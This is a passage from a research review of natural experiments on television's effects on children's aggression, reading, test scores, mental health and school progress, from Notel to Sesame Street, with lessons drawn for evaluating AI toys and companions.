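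The review also identifies two results that fit badly with the idea that years of television make children aggressive. First, Notel's children were no less aggressive than the others in 1973, except that they were less verbally aggressive than Multitel's. If television had a lasting effect, children in the other two towns should already have been much more aggressive. Instead, Notel's children started at about the same level and became more aggressive, so by 1975 they were probably the most physically aggressive of the three groups on the playground, despite having had the least exposure to television. Second, how much television children in Unitel and Multitel watched in 1973 did not significantly predict how aggressive they were in 1975. Children who watched more in 1975 were more aggressive that year, but this comparison of heavy and light viewers cannot show whether viewing led to aggression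 or aggression led to viewing.

Joy's explanation for the first problem was that television was new and exciting in Notel, and excited children are more likely to lash out. The theory that children copied specific acts from the screen fits the evidence less well, because observers saw the same kinds of aggression in all three towns, and aggressive children named much the same favourite programmes as other children. Joy expected the increase to last, since children would learn from television that aggression works. But excitement at something new ought to wear off, and two visits were too few to show whether it did.

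*Television and Violent Crime* (Centerwall, 1993) describes a study in northern Manitoba that offers some evidence that television makes children more aggressive. Gary Granzberg and colleagues at the University of Winnipeg observed 49 boys in two Indigenous communities, one of which got television in 1973 and the other in 1977. The boys in the first community became more aggressive after television arrived, while those in the second did not until they got television too. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for two increases at different times than for one. However, the sample is very small, and the novelty of television could explain both increases as well as any other cause.

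### Learning to read

The evidence on reading is more limited than is often assumed. *The Relations of Early Television Viewing to School Readiness and Vocabulary* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2001) summarises Corteen and Williams's chapter on reading in the 1986 book as finding weak negative effects in grades 2 and 3 and none in grade 8.

Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins, psychologists at the University of Massachusetts, reviewed the wider literature for the US Education Department and reached a similar view. Walsh (1988), in *Key Beliefs About TV’s Ill Effects Remain Unproven, Study Finds*, reports that they found little evidence that television displaced reading, and concluded that its arrival may lower reading achievement, but only weakly and temporarily, during the first years of school.

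A reading loss at seven that disappears by thirteen would fit the small, uncertain gain in teenagers' reading scores in the American study. It would also make sense if beginners need practice to become fluent and television reduces that practice. The older children in Schramm's study read as many books as before, but Teletown's first-graders read far fewer comics, which may be much of what six-year-olds choose to read. Nobody tested whether reading fewer comics made them less fluent.

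### Conversation and going out

The 1986 book's findings on daily life bear most directly on AI companions. According to Ledingham and colleagues, Williams and Handford found that after television arrived people spent less time

- asleep
- in conversation
- at social gatherings outside the home
- on reading, knitting and writing
- on housework
- on sports and community activities.

The review gives no amounts, so it is hard to know whether families lost five minutes of talk a day or fifty. The direction of the change is more believable than the other Notel findings because other studies agree with it. Children went to bed later in Teletown and in Cambridge, and Olken's study of Indonesian villages found less social activity where reception was better.

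The finding covers adults as well as children, so a child in Notel who watched no television could still lose conversation because a parent was watching. Researchers have since recorded talk between parents and toddlers directly, which measures that loss much better. With an AI companion, a child could also lose conversation by asking it questions they would otherwise have asked a parent.

### One town

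The theses compare children, but only one town got television, so a local event could be mistaken for an effect of television. If Notel's school had cut back on playground supervision in 1974, fights would have risen there and not in Unitel. Williams had three towns, compared with Gentzkow and Shapiro's 136 markets.

The change of observers is less worrying. Centerwall notes that the team used new observers in 1975 so that nobody would remember how the children had behaved before. Even if the new observers were stricter, the comparison between towns would hold as long as the same people observed all three.

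The project also measured many outcomes. The description of the 1986 book on AbeBooks' *The Impact of Television* page lists thinking, vocabulary, reading, leisure and aggression, in some cases for adults as well as children. With that many outcomes, a few would probably change by chance in Notel, and those are the ones people remember. The losses of sleep and sociability are the most trustworthy findings because they also appeared in other places. The early reading loss is plausible and small. The playground result was consistent across several measures in Notel, but how long it lasted is unknown. The fall in idea generation depends on a single test.

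No one could repeat the study with more towns. Robert Hornik, a communications researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Walsh in 1988 that television's effects had become hard to measure partly because "there is not anybody who isn't watching any television".

### How the story grew

Some retellings exaggerate Notel's size or isolation. McMillen's popular online comic, *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, calls it the last major town in North America without television reception, but Joy calls all three towns small. Centerwall describes Notel as remote, while the book's description calls the towns "non-isolated". Isolation matters because a town cut off from the world would be a poor match for the other two. Even Radiotown, 200 miles from a station, was not cut off, since more than half its schoolchildren had seen television somewhere.

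In *What Television Chases Out of Life*, an article for a teachers' magazine, Winn writes that Notel's children scored significantly higher than the others on "creativity and reading comprehension" before television came, and had dropped to the others' level a year after. The second round of tests was in fact given after two years. "Creativity" was one of two idea tests in the 1977 thesis, and the reading effect was weak and limited to the youngest grades. Winn leaves out the vocabulary and block-design tests, where television made no difference.

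Centerwall goes much further. He reports that aggression among Notel's children rose by 160%. That figure comes from the 45 children the team followed, about 15 of them in Notel if the towns contributed equally. He does not mention the two results that troubled the Canadian reviewers. He cites Notel alongside other studies and a comparison of homicide rates in the United States, Canada and South Africa, where television was banned until 1975, and concludes that without television the United States would have 10,000 fewer homicides a year.

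Centerwall uses a bell curve to extend the finding about shoving to murder. He supposes that everyone falls on a single scale of aggressiveness and that murderers are the most aggressive one person in 20,000. If television moves 8% of the population from below the average to above it, the whole curve shifts by about 0.2 SD, and the share of people beyond the murderers' threshold slightly more than doubles. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that playground fights and homicide lie on the same scale, that the distribution keeps its bell shape out to one person in 20,000, and that television shifts everyone equally. The Notel study tested none of these assumptions, and American homicide rates fell steeply during the 1990s, when nearly every home had a television.

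## Cable, commercial and digital television in Norway, Italy and Britain

The American and Canadian studies covered places getting television for the first time. In later roll-outs, almost every home already had a set and gained more channels. An extra hour of cartoons could replace an hour of television news as easily as an hour of play. Researchers have studied four of these roll-outs, one in Norway, two in Italy and one in Britain, and the results conflict even on whether children's test scores went up or down.

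### Cable in Norway

Until the early 1980s most Norwegians could watch only one channel, from the state broadcaster NRK, which had a duty to educate. The government then allowed local cable networks to carry commercial satellite channels. Laying cable was profitable only in densely populated areas, so by 2004 the networks reached about 40% of the population, and many of Norway's 430 municipalities had none. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2016) used this uneven spread to study people born between 1974 and 1987.

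For each person, the researchers added up the share of local households that cable reached in each of the first 18 years of life. Ten years in a municipality with half its households covered would count as five years. Families could move to get cable, so they used coverage in the municipality of birth as an instrument for coverage where the child lived. They compared people born in the same municipality in different years and allowed for changes over time within each county. Of the 1980 municipality features they checked, only population density predicted how much cable a municipality later got.

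Norwegian men took a test of arithmetic, word similarities and figures before military service. Each year of full cable coverage lowered their scores by 0.005 SD and their chance of finishing high school by age 21 by 0.33 percentage points. The evidence for the fall in scores is weaker, because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Women's chance of finishing high school did not change, and there are no test scores for them.

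These effects are small. The average boy had 3.3 years of coverage, which would have lowered his ability test score by less than one percentile point. Hernæs and his co-authors calculate that 18 years of full coverage would lower IQ by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as missing half a year of school. When they compared brothers who had different amounts of cable because of their ages, they got the same estimate, but its margin of error was so wide that it adds little evidence.

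### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi built Mediaset, Italy's first big commercial television network, by buying up local stations in the early 1980s. In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good signal from it, and by the end of 1990 nearly all could. About 90% of its airtime was light entertainment and films, and it broadcast no news until 1991. The state broadcaster RAI gave more than half its airtime to news and educational programmes.

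Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used differences in the 1985 signal caused by terrain, as Olken did in Indonesia, and compared towns within small areas. Towns with better reception still had slightly richer and better-educated residents. They adjusted for this, and any remaining bias would probably understate any harm.

In a 2012 survey of adult skills, people who were under 10 in 1985 scored 16.8 points lower in numeracy and 12.6 points lower in literacy for each standard deviation increase in signal strength. Durante and his co-authors put these losses at about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation. People first exposed between 10 and 24 showed no clear loss. The survey had only 4,598 adults of all ages, and the numeracy loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

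Military records suggest a much smaller effect. Among 1.36 million men who were between 7 and 12 in 1985, each additional SD of signal strength lowered intelligence scores by 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Based on the share of men with the lowest scores, one SD on this scale is about 1.3 points, so the loss was only about 0.02 to 0.03 SD. Towns with early reception had on average about three more years of Mediaset than the others, so the loss was about 0.01 SD per year, not far from the Norwegian figure. The tests were different, but the military estimate deserves more weight because its sample was much larger.

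The study was mainly about voting. Each standard deviation increase in signal strength raised the vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994 by 0.85 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.3. People who had been under 10 in 1985 were also about 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a voluntary association as adults, though that estimate has a wide range.

### The digital switchover in Italy and Britain

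Between 2008 and 2012 Italy and Britain switched off the analogue signal one area at a time. Households had to get digital reception to keep watching, and this gave them many more channels.

Italy went from seven national channels to more than a hundred, about a dozen of them for children. In *More Channels, Lower Scores*, Caria, Checchi and colleagues (2026) counted 12 hours of children's entertainment a day across all channels in 2007 and 179 in 2013. Children's daily viewing of two of the new channels rose from about 5 minutes to nearly 30, but they hardly watched the one educational channel.

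The study compared pupils aged about 7 to 14 in areas that had switched to digital television with pupils in areas that had not yet switched. After two years, the switch had lowered literacy scores by 0.08 SD and maths scores by 0.12 SD. Although the data include over eight million tests, the estimates depend on only ten areas, because the other six had switched before national testing began in 2010. The usual standard errors are unreliable with so few areas, so the study repeated the analysis 200 times with the switch-off dates shuffled among the areas. Only about 1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the one estimated from the actual dates.

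The share of homes with a digital decoder rose from 40% to 80% around the switch. Dividing by this increase, the paper estimates that children whose homes gained access lost 0.20 SD in literacy and 0.30 SD in maths. These losses seem too large, since the maths loss is more than half the gain in scores at age 14 from two years of the Perry preschool programme. The division also assumes that children who already had a decoder lost nothing, but they could watch the new children's channels too.

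Another problem is that class teachers typed in pupils' answers in the early years of the tests. This gave them an incentive to correct some of the answers, according to an earlier version of the study, *TV Digital Transition in Italy and the Impact on Pupils’ Academic Performance* (Caria, Checchi and Paolini, 2025). If such corrections died out faster in some areas than in others, the resulting change in scores would look like an effect of television.

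In Britain, the switch to digital television increased the number of channels from 5 to 40. Its timing depended on the engineering of transmitters built in the 1960s and 1970s. Nieto Castro (2019), in *Television, Time Use and Academic Achievement*, linked the switch dates to test results for pupils aged 10 or 11 at about 16,000 English schools. Scores rose by 0.028 SD after the switch. The gain was 0.07 to 0.09 SD among schools in the bottom half of the 2008 results. Estimates for the top half were slightly negative and could be due to chance.

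Nieto Castro's published article, *Television and Academic Achievement* (2025), also found that scores rose and that disadvantaged pupils accounted for the gain. In the 2019 draft, the effect disappeared after three years, but *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?*, Lund University's summary of the published article, reports that scores were still higher after four years.

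The draft's method can use areas that switched early as a comparison for areas that switched later, which can bias its estimate if the effect of the switch grows or fades over time. The Italian paper uses a newer method that avoids this. The draft also clusters its standard errors by region, and England has few regions, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the 0.008 to 0.048 SD that its figures imply.

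### British children's weight and mental health

British children had higher test scores but also more emotional and behavioural problems after the switch to digital television. *The effect of TV viewing on children's obesity risk and mental well-being* (Nieto and Suhrcke, 2021) linked the same switchover dates to a yearly survey of children across the UK. The survey's "total difficulties" score, which is higher for children with more of these problems, was stable before the switch, then rose soon after it and kept rising.

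They estimate that an extra hour of television a week for a year raised the difficulties score by 3.5%. It may also have raised children's body mass index by 1%, or about 0.2 points for a child with an index of 19, but they call the evidence on weight only suggestive. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the switch affected children only by making them watch more. This may be wrong, because Nieto Castro (2023) found in *Television and the Labour Supply* that mothers were more likely to work part-time after the switch and did less housework. Changes in parents' work could also affect a child's mood, diet or school results.

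The two British studies explain opposite results in related ways. Nieto Castro found that after the switch, children, especially those from poorer families, were less likely to drink alcohol, while their homework time did not change. He concluded that television had replaced activities that were worse for school results. Nieto and Suhrcke found that children spent less time on social and physical activities, which they blame for the decline in mental health. Both explanations can be true, since a child who stays in may avoid trouble and also see less of their friends.

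### Cable and autism in American counties

In the studies discussed so far, access to the new channels depended mainly on things families didn't choose, such as hills or switch-off dates. In *Positive and Negative Mental Health Consequences of Early Childhood Television Watching*, Waldman, Nicholson and Adilov (2012) relied on a weaker source of variation, cable subscriptions, which families do choose. Using figures for American counties from 1972 to 1992, they compared cable subscription rates when a group of children was under three with the group's later rates of diagnosis. Where more families had cable, doctors later diagnosed more autism and less mental retardation, the term then used for intellectual disability. They concluded that early television has important effects on health, both good and bad.

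The design does deal with the objection that autistic children may watch more television than others, since there are too few of them to have much effect on how many homes in a county subscribe to cable.

However, subscribing to cable is a choice, and it costs money. Richer counties may have had both more cable and more specialists who could recognise autism. Diagnosis was also changing. The main American psychiatric manual first listed autism as a separate diagnosis in 1980, and doctors who learned about it may have started to diagnose autism in children whom they would previously have diagnosed with mental retardation. If they did this sooner in counties with more cable, autism diagnoses would rise with cable and mental retardation diagnoses would fall, which is what Waldman and his co-authors found.

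Adding the two diagnoses together would be one way to check for relabelling, which would leave the total unchanged. The study is weak evidence that television causes autism. It would be more convincing if cable had reached some counties early for reasons unrelated to income or medicine.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out the autism study because its design is much weaker. The effects are in different units, so their signs are easier to compare than their sizes.

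| Study | What decided access | Age when exposed | Outcome | Effect | 95% range or strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernæs and colleagues, Norway | Where laying cable paid | 0–18 | Men's ability score | −0.005 SD per year of coverage | −0.011 to just above 0 |
| | | | Men finishing high school | −0.33 points per year | −0.62 to −0.04 |
| | | | Women finishing high school | −0.02 points per year | −0.31 to +0.27 |
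| Durante and colleagues, Italy | Terrain | Under 10 in 1985 | Adult numeracy | −16.8 points per SD of signal | −31.7 to −2.0 |
| | | | Adult literacy | −12.6 points per SD of signal | −27.0 to +1.9 |
| Caria and colleagues, Italy | Switch-off dates | About 7–14 | Literacy | −0.08 SD after two years | p = 0.01 |
| | | | Maths | −0.12 SD after two years | p = 0.01 |
| Nieto Castro, England | Switch-off dates | Up to 10–11 | School test scores | +0.028 SD | +0.008 to +0.048 |
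| Nieto and Suhrcke, UK | Switch-off dates | About 10–15 | Total difficulties score | +3.5% per extra weekly hour | Strong, in the authors' view |
| | | | Body mass index | +1.0% per extra weekly hour | Suggestive |

### Why the results differ

The programmes, the activities that television replaced and the age of the children could each explain the disagreement. Countries differ in all three, as well as in their schools and tests, so comparing countries can't separate the effects of the three. Comparing groups of children within one roll-out is more informative.

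**Programmes.** In Norway and in both Italian cases, the new channels brought much more light entertainment, and scores fell. In Britain, according to Nieto Castro, the mix of programmes people watched did not change, and scores rose. This fits the idea that entertainment lowers scores. But his figures cover viewers of all ages, so children's viewing may have changed more. American children in the 1950s also watched mostly light entertainment, and the average pupil showed no sign of harm. None of the four roll-outs gave similar children different programmes, so none tests the idea directly. The Italian switchover can't show whether better programmes would have helped, because children ignored the educational channel. Studies of *Sesame Street* are a much better test.

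In Norwegian surveys, boys with cable at home read about five minutes less a day than boys without it, while girls read the same amount with or without it. If cable replaced some of boys' reading, that could explain why only men's school completion fell. However, families who chose cable may have differed from those without it in other ways. The gap between men and women in the main results could also be due to chance, although it was wider and clearer in the 21 largest municipalities.

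Italian primary schools provide a better test because some finish at midday and others in the afternoon. Children who are home all afternoon have more time to watch, so they should lose more if television harms learning by taking up free time. In literacy they did, losing 0.15 SD compared with 0.03 SD in full-day schools. In maths the losses were 0.15 SD in half-day schools and 0.17 SD in full-day schools, so there is no sign of this effect.

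If the value of the replaced activity matters most, children from less educated families should fare better with television than others. This was true in 1950s America and in Britain. The 2025 version of the Italian study reports that in Norway, boys with highly educated parents lost the most, which also fits. Italy doesn't fit, because the 2025 version found that children of graduates lost less than others, and the 2026 version found no meaningful difference by parents' education. The disagreement between the two versions is also a reason not to rely much on results for small groups.

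**Age.** Italian primary pupils lost more than middle-school pupils (0.13 against 0.04 SD in literacy and 0.15 against 0.09 SD in maths), though chance could explain both differences. In Norway the estimated effect on ability was more than twice as large for exposure before 13 as for later exposure, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. Commercial television may not harm adults. Chadi and Hoffmann's *Television, health, and happiness* found that when commercial channels reached parts of West Germany in the late 1980s, adults watched more, became more satisfied with their lives and were no less healthy.

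Age could therefore affect the size of the harm, but it probably doesn't explain why some children benefited. The American preschoolers of the 1950s were younger than the Italian pupils, and on average television did not harm them. Caria and colleagues also cite a study of rural China that found entertainment television lowered teenagers' cognitive performance.

### The closest match

The Italian and British switchovers are the best pair to compare because they happened in the same years and involved the same technology. Caria and his co-authors suggest that their results differ from Nieto Castro's partly because they included younger children. But English pupils take their tests at almost the same age as Italian fifth-graders. The Italian study counts those fifth-graders as primary pupils, the group with the larger losses.

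School hours are a more promising explanation, but only for literacy. English primary schools run into the afternoon, so the fairest comparison is with Italian full-day schools. In those schools the literacy loss was close to zero, but the maths loss was as large as in half-day schools. In England the gain was larger in maths than in English.

That leaves the new Italian children's channels, the tests and the statistical methods as possible reasons for the difference in maths. Researchers could rule out the methods by analysing both countries' results in the same way. To test the effect of the channels, they would also need to know what children in each country watched before and after the switch.

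## Sesame Street and the effect of designed programmes

The new channels in Norway, Italy and Britain mostly brought more entertainment, so we can learn little from them about what a programme designed to teach can do. *Sesame Street*, which first aired in the United States on 10 November 1969, is a much better test. Its makers worked from a written list of things children should learn, tried out material on children and paid for outside evaluations. Reception was also far better in some counties than in others, so economists could study the programme's arrival as a natural experiment. There is good evidence that it helped children in their early school years, but much less evidence that the benefit lasted into adulthood.

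### How the programme was made

The producer Joan Ganz Cooney planned *Sesame Street* for children aged three to five, especially poor ones, at a time when nearly half of American school districts had no kindergarten. *Guidelines for better children's television programming* (Horne, 1973) gives an insider's account of how Cooney's company, the Children's Television Workshop, made the programme. In the summer of 1968 the Workshop held five three-day seminars where psychologists, teachers and researchers met writers and television producers.

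The staff drew up a list of goals from these discussions, dated 31 December 1968. They worded most of the goals as things a tester could watch a child do, so "The child can recite the alphabet" replaced "The child knows the alphabet". An asterisk marked the priorities, such as counting to 10 and naming a printed letter. The list went to the writers and to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which would evaluate the programme.

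The staff also tested material on children. A child at home could walk away at any moment, so one test measured how well each part of an episode held a child's attention:

1. A researcher sat one child three or four feet from a television showing the episode in black and white.
2. A second screen of about the same size, at an angle of about 45 degrees, showed colour slides that changed every 7.5 seconds.
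3. The researcher kept a continuous record of whether the child was looking at the television. The child was free to move around.
4. The next child watched the same episode, but the slides began at a different point, so that no scene always competed with the same slide.
5. The staff combined the records into a graph of attention and looked for what the high and low points had in common.

In one episode, a cartoon about the letter V and a violin had an attention score of 60 the first time it appeared and 96 the second time. A scene in which an actor introduced the same letter scored 58.

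A film could hold children's attention without teaching them its lesson. In December 1970, during the second season, researchers showed 26 children three short films about cooperation. The children were interested and mildly amused, but when questioned afterwards they did not understand "cooperation" or even "working together". The researchers advised that future films should show why cooperating was the best way to solve the problem. Producers had the final say on whether to follow such advice.

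### The ETS trials and the 1975 re-analysis

Ball and Bogatz (1970), in *The First Year of Sesame Street*, tested 943 children before and after the first season. The Educational Testing Service had encouraged some randomly chosen families to watch, but so many of the other children watched too that the study had to compare heavy and light viewers instead. *Time* reported that disadvantaged children who rarely watched improved by 9%, while those who watched more than five times a week improved by 24%. Parents who made sure their children watched may also have taught them more in other ways.

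The second-year trial was better. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, a home needed cable to get good reception, and in Los Angeles it needed a set that could pick up a particular type of signal. ETS randomly chose low-income families to receive cable or a converter, and encouraged them to watch. According to the summary in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016), scores on a standard vocabulary test rose by 1.7 points among children in the chosen families and fell by 3.7 points among the others. The difference of 5.4 points is 0.36 SD, enough to move an average child to the 64th percentile.

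More than two thirds of that difference came from the fall in the comparison group's scores. The test scores children against others of the same age, so these children had probably learned words more slowly than most, rather than forgotten them. If so, the programme mainly kept poor children from falling further behind. The trial involved only a few hundred children.

In 1975 Thomas Cook and colleagues published a re-analysis of the ETS data. Buckingham's *Measuring and debating effectiveness* describes their two main criticisms. The first was that ETS had not separated the effect of the programme from the effect of encouraging families to watch it. Urging parents to make sure a child watches also tells them that letters and numbers matter, which could lead them to teach these at home. Among children whose families got no encouragement, Cook's team found gains only in letters, numbers and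 relational ideas such as size and position, and these gains were very small or could have been due to chance.

The second criticism was that the programme probably widened the achievement gap between rich and poor children. Audience figures suggested that better-off children were more likely to watch. Poorer parents who received encouragement also spent less time reading with their children, a clear case of displacement. Cook concluded that it was "probably increasing achievement gaps in those domains where it effectively teaches".

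In their reply, Ball and Bogatz disputed the technical points and wrote that closing the gap had never been a goal. Buckingham found that aim in many of the Workshop's documents and called the denial implausible. In a 1998 interview, Cooney said the programme had raised both groups, but "we couldn't close the gap because everyone was running faster".

Cook was right that the trials could not separate the effects of the programme from those of the encouragement to watch it. Separating them requires comparing children who differed only in whether their television could receive the programme.

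### Why reception varied

Kearney and Levine made that comparison for the whole country in *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), the published version of their study. It relies on a consequence of the licence freeze. When the FCC lifted the freeze in 1952, it made room for more stations by opening a new band of frequencies, called UHF, for channels above 13. The older channels, 2 to 13, used VHF.

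*Sesame Street* aired mainly on public stations, many of them on UHF. UHF signals did not travel as far as VHF signals, and hills and buildings blocked them more easily. Manufacturers did not have to build UHF tuners into new sets until 1964, and in 1969 only 54% of homes with a television had a UHF tuner. Los Angeles, Washington and much of Ohio could get the programme only on UHF.

No one had measured how many homes could receive each public station, because such surveys existed to set advertising prices and public stations sold no advertising. So Kearney and Levine took the figures for commercial stations and worked out how coverage depended on frequency band, distance, tower height and power. For a tower in the same county, their formula gives coverage of about 94% of homes for a VHF station and 52% for a UHF station, before small adjustments for height and power. They applied the formula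 to the stations that carried *Sesame Street* and estimated that 65% of American homes could receive the programme.

Actual coverage would partly measure wealth, because richer families were more likely to own a newer set with a UHF tuner. Predicted coverage avoids this problem because it depends only on the stations' equipment and location.

### Being in the right grade

The outcome was whether a person was in the expected school grade for their age in the 1980 census, or had finished high school if over 18. Pupils who had started late or repeated a year were behind. The study compared people born between 1959 and 1963, who were mostly at school when the programme began, with people born between 1964 and 1968, who were not. This is difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure:

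G = β·(Y × C) + county + (state × birth year) + X + ε

- G is 1 if the person was in the right grade and 0 if not.
- Y is 1 for people who were below school age in 1969 and 0 for older ones.
- C is the share of homes in the county that could receive the programme.
- The county term removes fixed differences between counties.
- The state and birth-year term absorbs changes across a whole state, such as a new welfare policy.
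- X covers race, sex, the mother's education, whether the county had the food stamp programme yet, and its spending on Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children.
- ε is everything else.

The estimate of β was 0.105, so going from no coverage to full coverage would raise the share of pupils in the right grade by 10.5 percentage points. Few places were at either extreme. Coverage averaged 55% in counties with weak reception and 83% in counties with strong reception, so Kearney and Levine use a difference of 30 points:

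0.30 × 0.105 ≈ 0.032

That is 3.2 percentage points, or about one child in a class of 30. Since 20.3% of the sample were behind, it is a reduction of about 16%. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.7 to 4.6 points. The published article has the same 16% figure, according to an interview with Kearney in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019).

The timing of the gains supports the claim that the programme caused them. The table shows how much children gained from 30 percentage points more coverage, by when they were due to start school, compared with children due to start before 1967.

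| Due to start school | Change in share in the right grade (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1967–68 | −0.1 |
| 1969 | +2.3 |
| 1970–72 | +3.5 |
| 1973–74 | +3.7 |

Counties with good reception were not improving faster than the others before the programme began, and the two groups were similar in 1970, when about 45% of adults in each had not finished high school. Any other explanation would require something else to have improved in the well-covered counties around the time the programme began.

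The size of the effect is less certain. A simpler comparison, not limited to counties in the same state, gives 1.5 to 2 points. The separate estimates for white, black and Hispanic children average about 2.3 points when weighted by sample size. In a rough check by Kearney and Levine, a child who scored one point higher on a vocabulary test before school was 0.22 percentage points more likely to be in the right grade at 15 or 16. The trial's gain of 5.4 points in vocabulary would therefore add 1.2 percentage points for a child who watched, and only about 0.4 for a 30-point rise in coverage. The programme may have taught useful things that a vocabulary test misses, but 0.4 is still far below the other estimates. The true effect is probably nearer 2 points than 3.

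### Who gained

| Group | Share behind their grade | Gain from 30 more points of coverage (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boys | 24.0% | 3.8 |
| Girls | 16.6% | 2.4 |
| Black children | 29.7% | 3.2 |
| White children | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| Hispanic children | 29.2% | 2.2 |

The difference between boys and girls is statistically reliable, but the differences between racial groups are not. The gain was also larger in poorer places. In a county where two thirds of adults had not finished high school, a 30-point increase in coverage raised the share of children in the right grade for their age by about 5.8 points.

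This is partial evidence against Cook's prediction of a widening gap. The census data did not allow a good comparison of rich and poor families, so the finding is about poor counties rather than poor families, and the better-off children in those counties could have gained the most. The study also left out small counties, which were poorer on average. But the pattern matches Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that children from the least advantaged homes probably gained most from ordinary television. Only 9% of three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970, so for most viewers the programme did not replace any teaching outside the home.

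### Effects in adulthood

In the 1990 census, people who had better Sesame Street coverage as small children were no more likely to have finished high school or gone to college. In the 2000 census, 30 percentage points more coverage was associated with wages a little under 1% higher, but this difference could be due to chance.

An effect on wages would be hard to detect even if it were real. People who had been in the right grade as teenagers later earned about 27% more than those who had been behind, so if 3% more pupils are in the right grade, average wages should rise by about 0.8%. The margin of error on the wage estimate is larger than that, at about 0.9 points either way. The test scores are more discouraging. Kearney and Levine found no reliable gain in a separate survey of pupils in their last year of high school, even though they could have detected a gain in maths of about 0.04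 standard deviations. The early advantage may have faded by then.

Effects on attitudes may have lasted longer. Duquennois and Zeng, in *Casting roles, casting votes*, used the same coverage estimates and also found no long-run effect on education or income. But decades later, people who had lived in high-coverage counties when they were young enough to watch were 4.2 percentage points more likely to vote. White people in this group also showed less bias against black people on a psychological test. The programme had a racially mixed cast, and its makers wanted to encourage racial tolerance. The bias result is weaker evidence than the voting result because it comes from people who chose to take the test online.

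### Versions made for other countries

*Effects of Sesame Street* (Mares and Pan, 2013) combined 24 studies of 10,596 children in 15 countries outside the United States. Many watched versions with local characters and goals, such as malaria prevention in Indonesia. On average, exposure to the programme was associated with scores 0.29 SD higher (95% range 0.20 to 0.39), equivalent to moving a child from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

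| Outcome | Average effect (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| Letters, numbers and other cognitive skills | 0.28 |
| Knowledge of the world, including health and safety | 0.34 |
| Social reasoning and attitudes to other groups | 0.19 |

The effect of Sesame Street was 0.29 SD in both richer and poorer countries. It was 0.38 in the four experiments and 0.26 in the twelve surveys, where heavier viewers may have differed from lighter ones in other ways. Some studies compared children with themselves a few months earlier, so part of the gain could have come from growing older. Sesame Workshop commissioned the meta-analysis and most of the studies in it, but agreed to provide every available report and not to restrict publication.

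These results do not extend to babies. Mares and Pan cite a study that followed 51 children from 6 to 30 months, in which early exposure to *Sesame Street* was associated with slightly smaller spoken vocabularies.

### Comparisons with preschool

Kearney and Levine wrote that *Sesame Street* had effects on progress through school similar to those of Head Start, at a cost of about $5 per child per year. Some newspapers concluded that it could replace preschool. The Heckman Equation, a website that promotes the economist James Heckman's work on early childhood, objected in *Lessons from Sesame Street* that the study had measured only access to a programme and a few fairly short-term outcomes. Preschool programmes can also provide health care, meals and help for parents.

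The objection is right, and Kearney and Levine agreed with it, writing in The New Republic that families should use the programme in addition to preschool, never instead of it. The comparison with Head Start also depended on extending their results to a jump from no coverage to full coverage, which they admitted was outside the range of their data.

Nixon administration officials had made the same argument for replacing Head Start, citing a cost of 65 cents a child for *Sesame Street* and over $1,000 for Head Start. Edward Zigler, who oversaw Head Start, asked them how long a poor child would have to watch the show before his teeth got filled.

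### Testing before release and measuring afterwards

The best time to run a trial is before most families have the product. ETS lost its first comparison group within one season because those children watched the programme too, and its second trial worked only because some homes still could not receive it. The maker of an AI toy could give it to randomly chosen families several months before it went on sale.

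Such a trial needs to measure more than whether children like the toy. The cooperation films held children's attention but taught them nothing about cooperation. Time spent talking to a chatbot, like time spent looking at a screen, measures attention rather than learning. Even tests of understanding can overstate how well a product teaches because, as Horne notes, children who know that questions are coming pay closer attention. Failing such a test is therefore a good reason to change the product, but passing is weak evidence that children will learn from it at home.

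The Workshop could test a film on a few dozen children because every viewer would see the same film. The maker of an AI toy can test only a sample of its conversations, and has to repeat the tests after each update.

Outside researchers also need the data. Cook's team could question the official results because it had access to the evaluators' data and re-analysed it. A similar check on an AI toy would depend on its maker releasing the recordings.

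Evaluators also have to decide early what to measure. According to Buckingham, ETS assessed far fewer goals than the curriculum contained, leaving out most of the social ones. As a result, evidence on whether the programme changed American viewers' racial attitudes in the long run took about fifty years to appear. Researchers studying AI companions could just as easily leave out whether a child still turns to other people for comfort, which they would need to record before the child gets a companion.

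## Screens at home, parents' talk and attachment

Williams's team reported that people in Notel spent less time in conversation after television came, but the published summary of that finding gives no amounts. Researchers can now measure lost talk directly by having toddlers wear a recorder for a whole day. Parents seem to talk less to small children while a screen is on. There is hardly any evidence on whether this weakens the children's attachment to their parents.

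### A recorder in a T-shirt pocket

Many of these studies use a system called LENA (Language Environment Analysis). The child wears a T-shirt with a small recorder in the front pocket, which picks up the sounds around the child for 16 hours. Software then splits the recording into types of sound and produces three counts.

- Adult words are all the words that adults speak within about three metres of the child, including words meant for someone else.
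- Child vocalisations are the child's own speech-like sounds. The definition in *Relations among Socioeconomic Status, Perceived Stress, and the Home Language Environment* is a stretch of speech of any length with at least 300 milliseconds of silence or other sound around it.
- Conversational turns are exchanges in which the child or an adult speaks and the other responds within five seconds.

The software detects voices but doesn't interpret what they say, so a father arguing on the phone adds to his daughter's adult word count, and a remark that happens to follow her babble within five seconds can count as a turn. Agreement with human transcribers is 82% for adult words, 76% for child vocalisations and 71% for television and other electronic noise, according to Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*. Researchers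 who used the recorder in a home with a talking toy would need to check how the software classifies the toy's voice, since a synthetic adult voice that answers within five seconds might be counted as a parent's.

### Recordings from 220 Australian families

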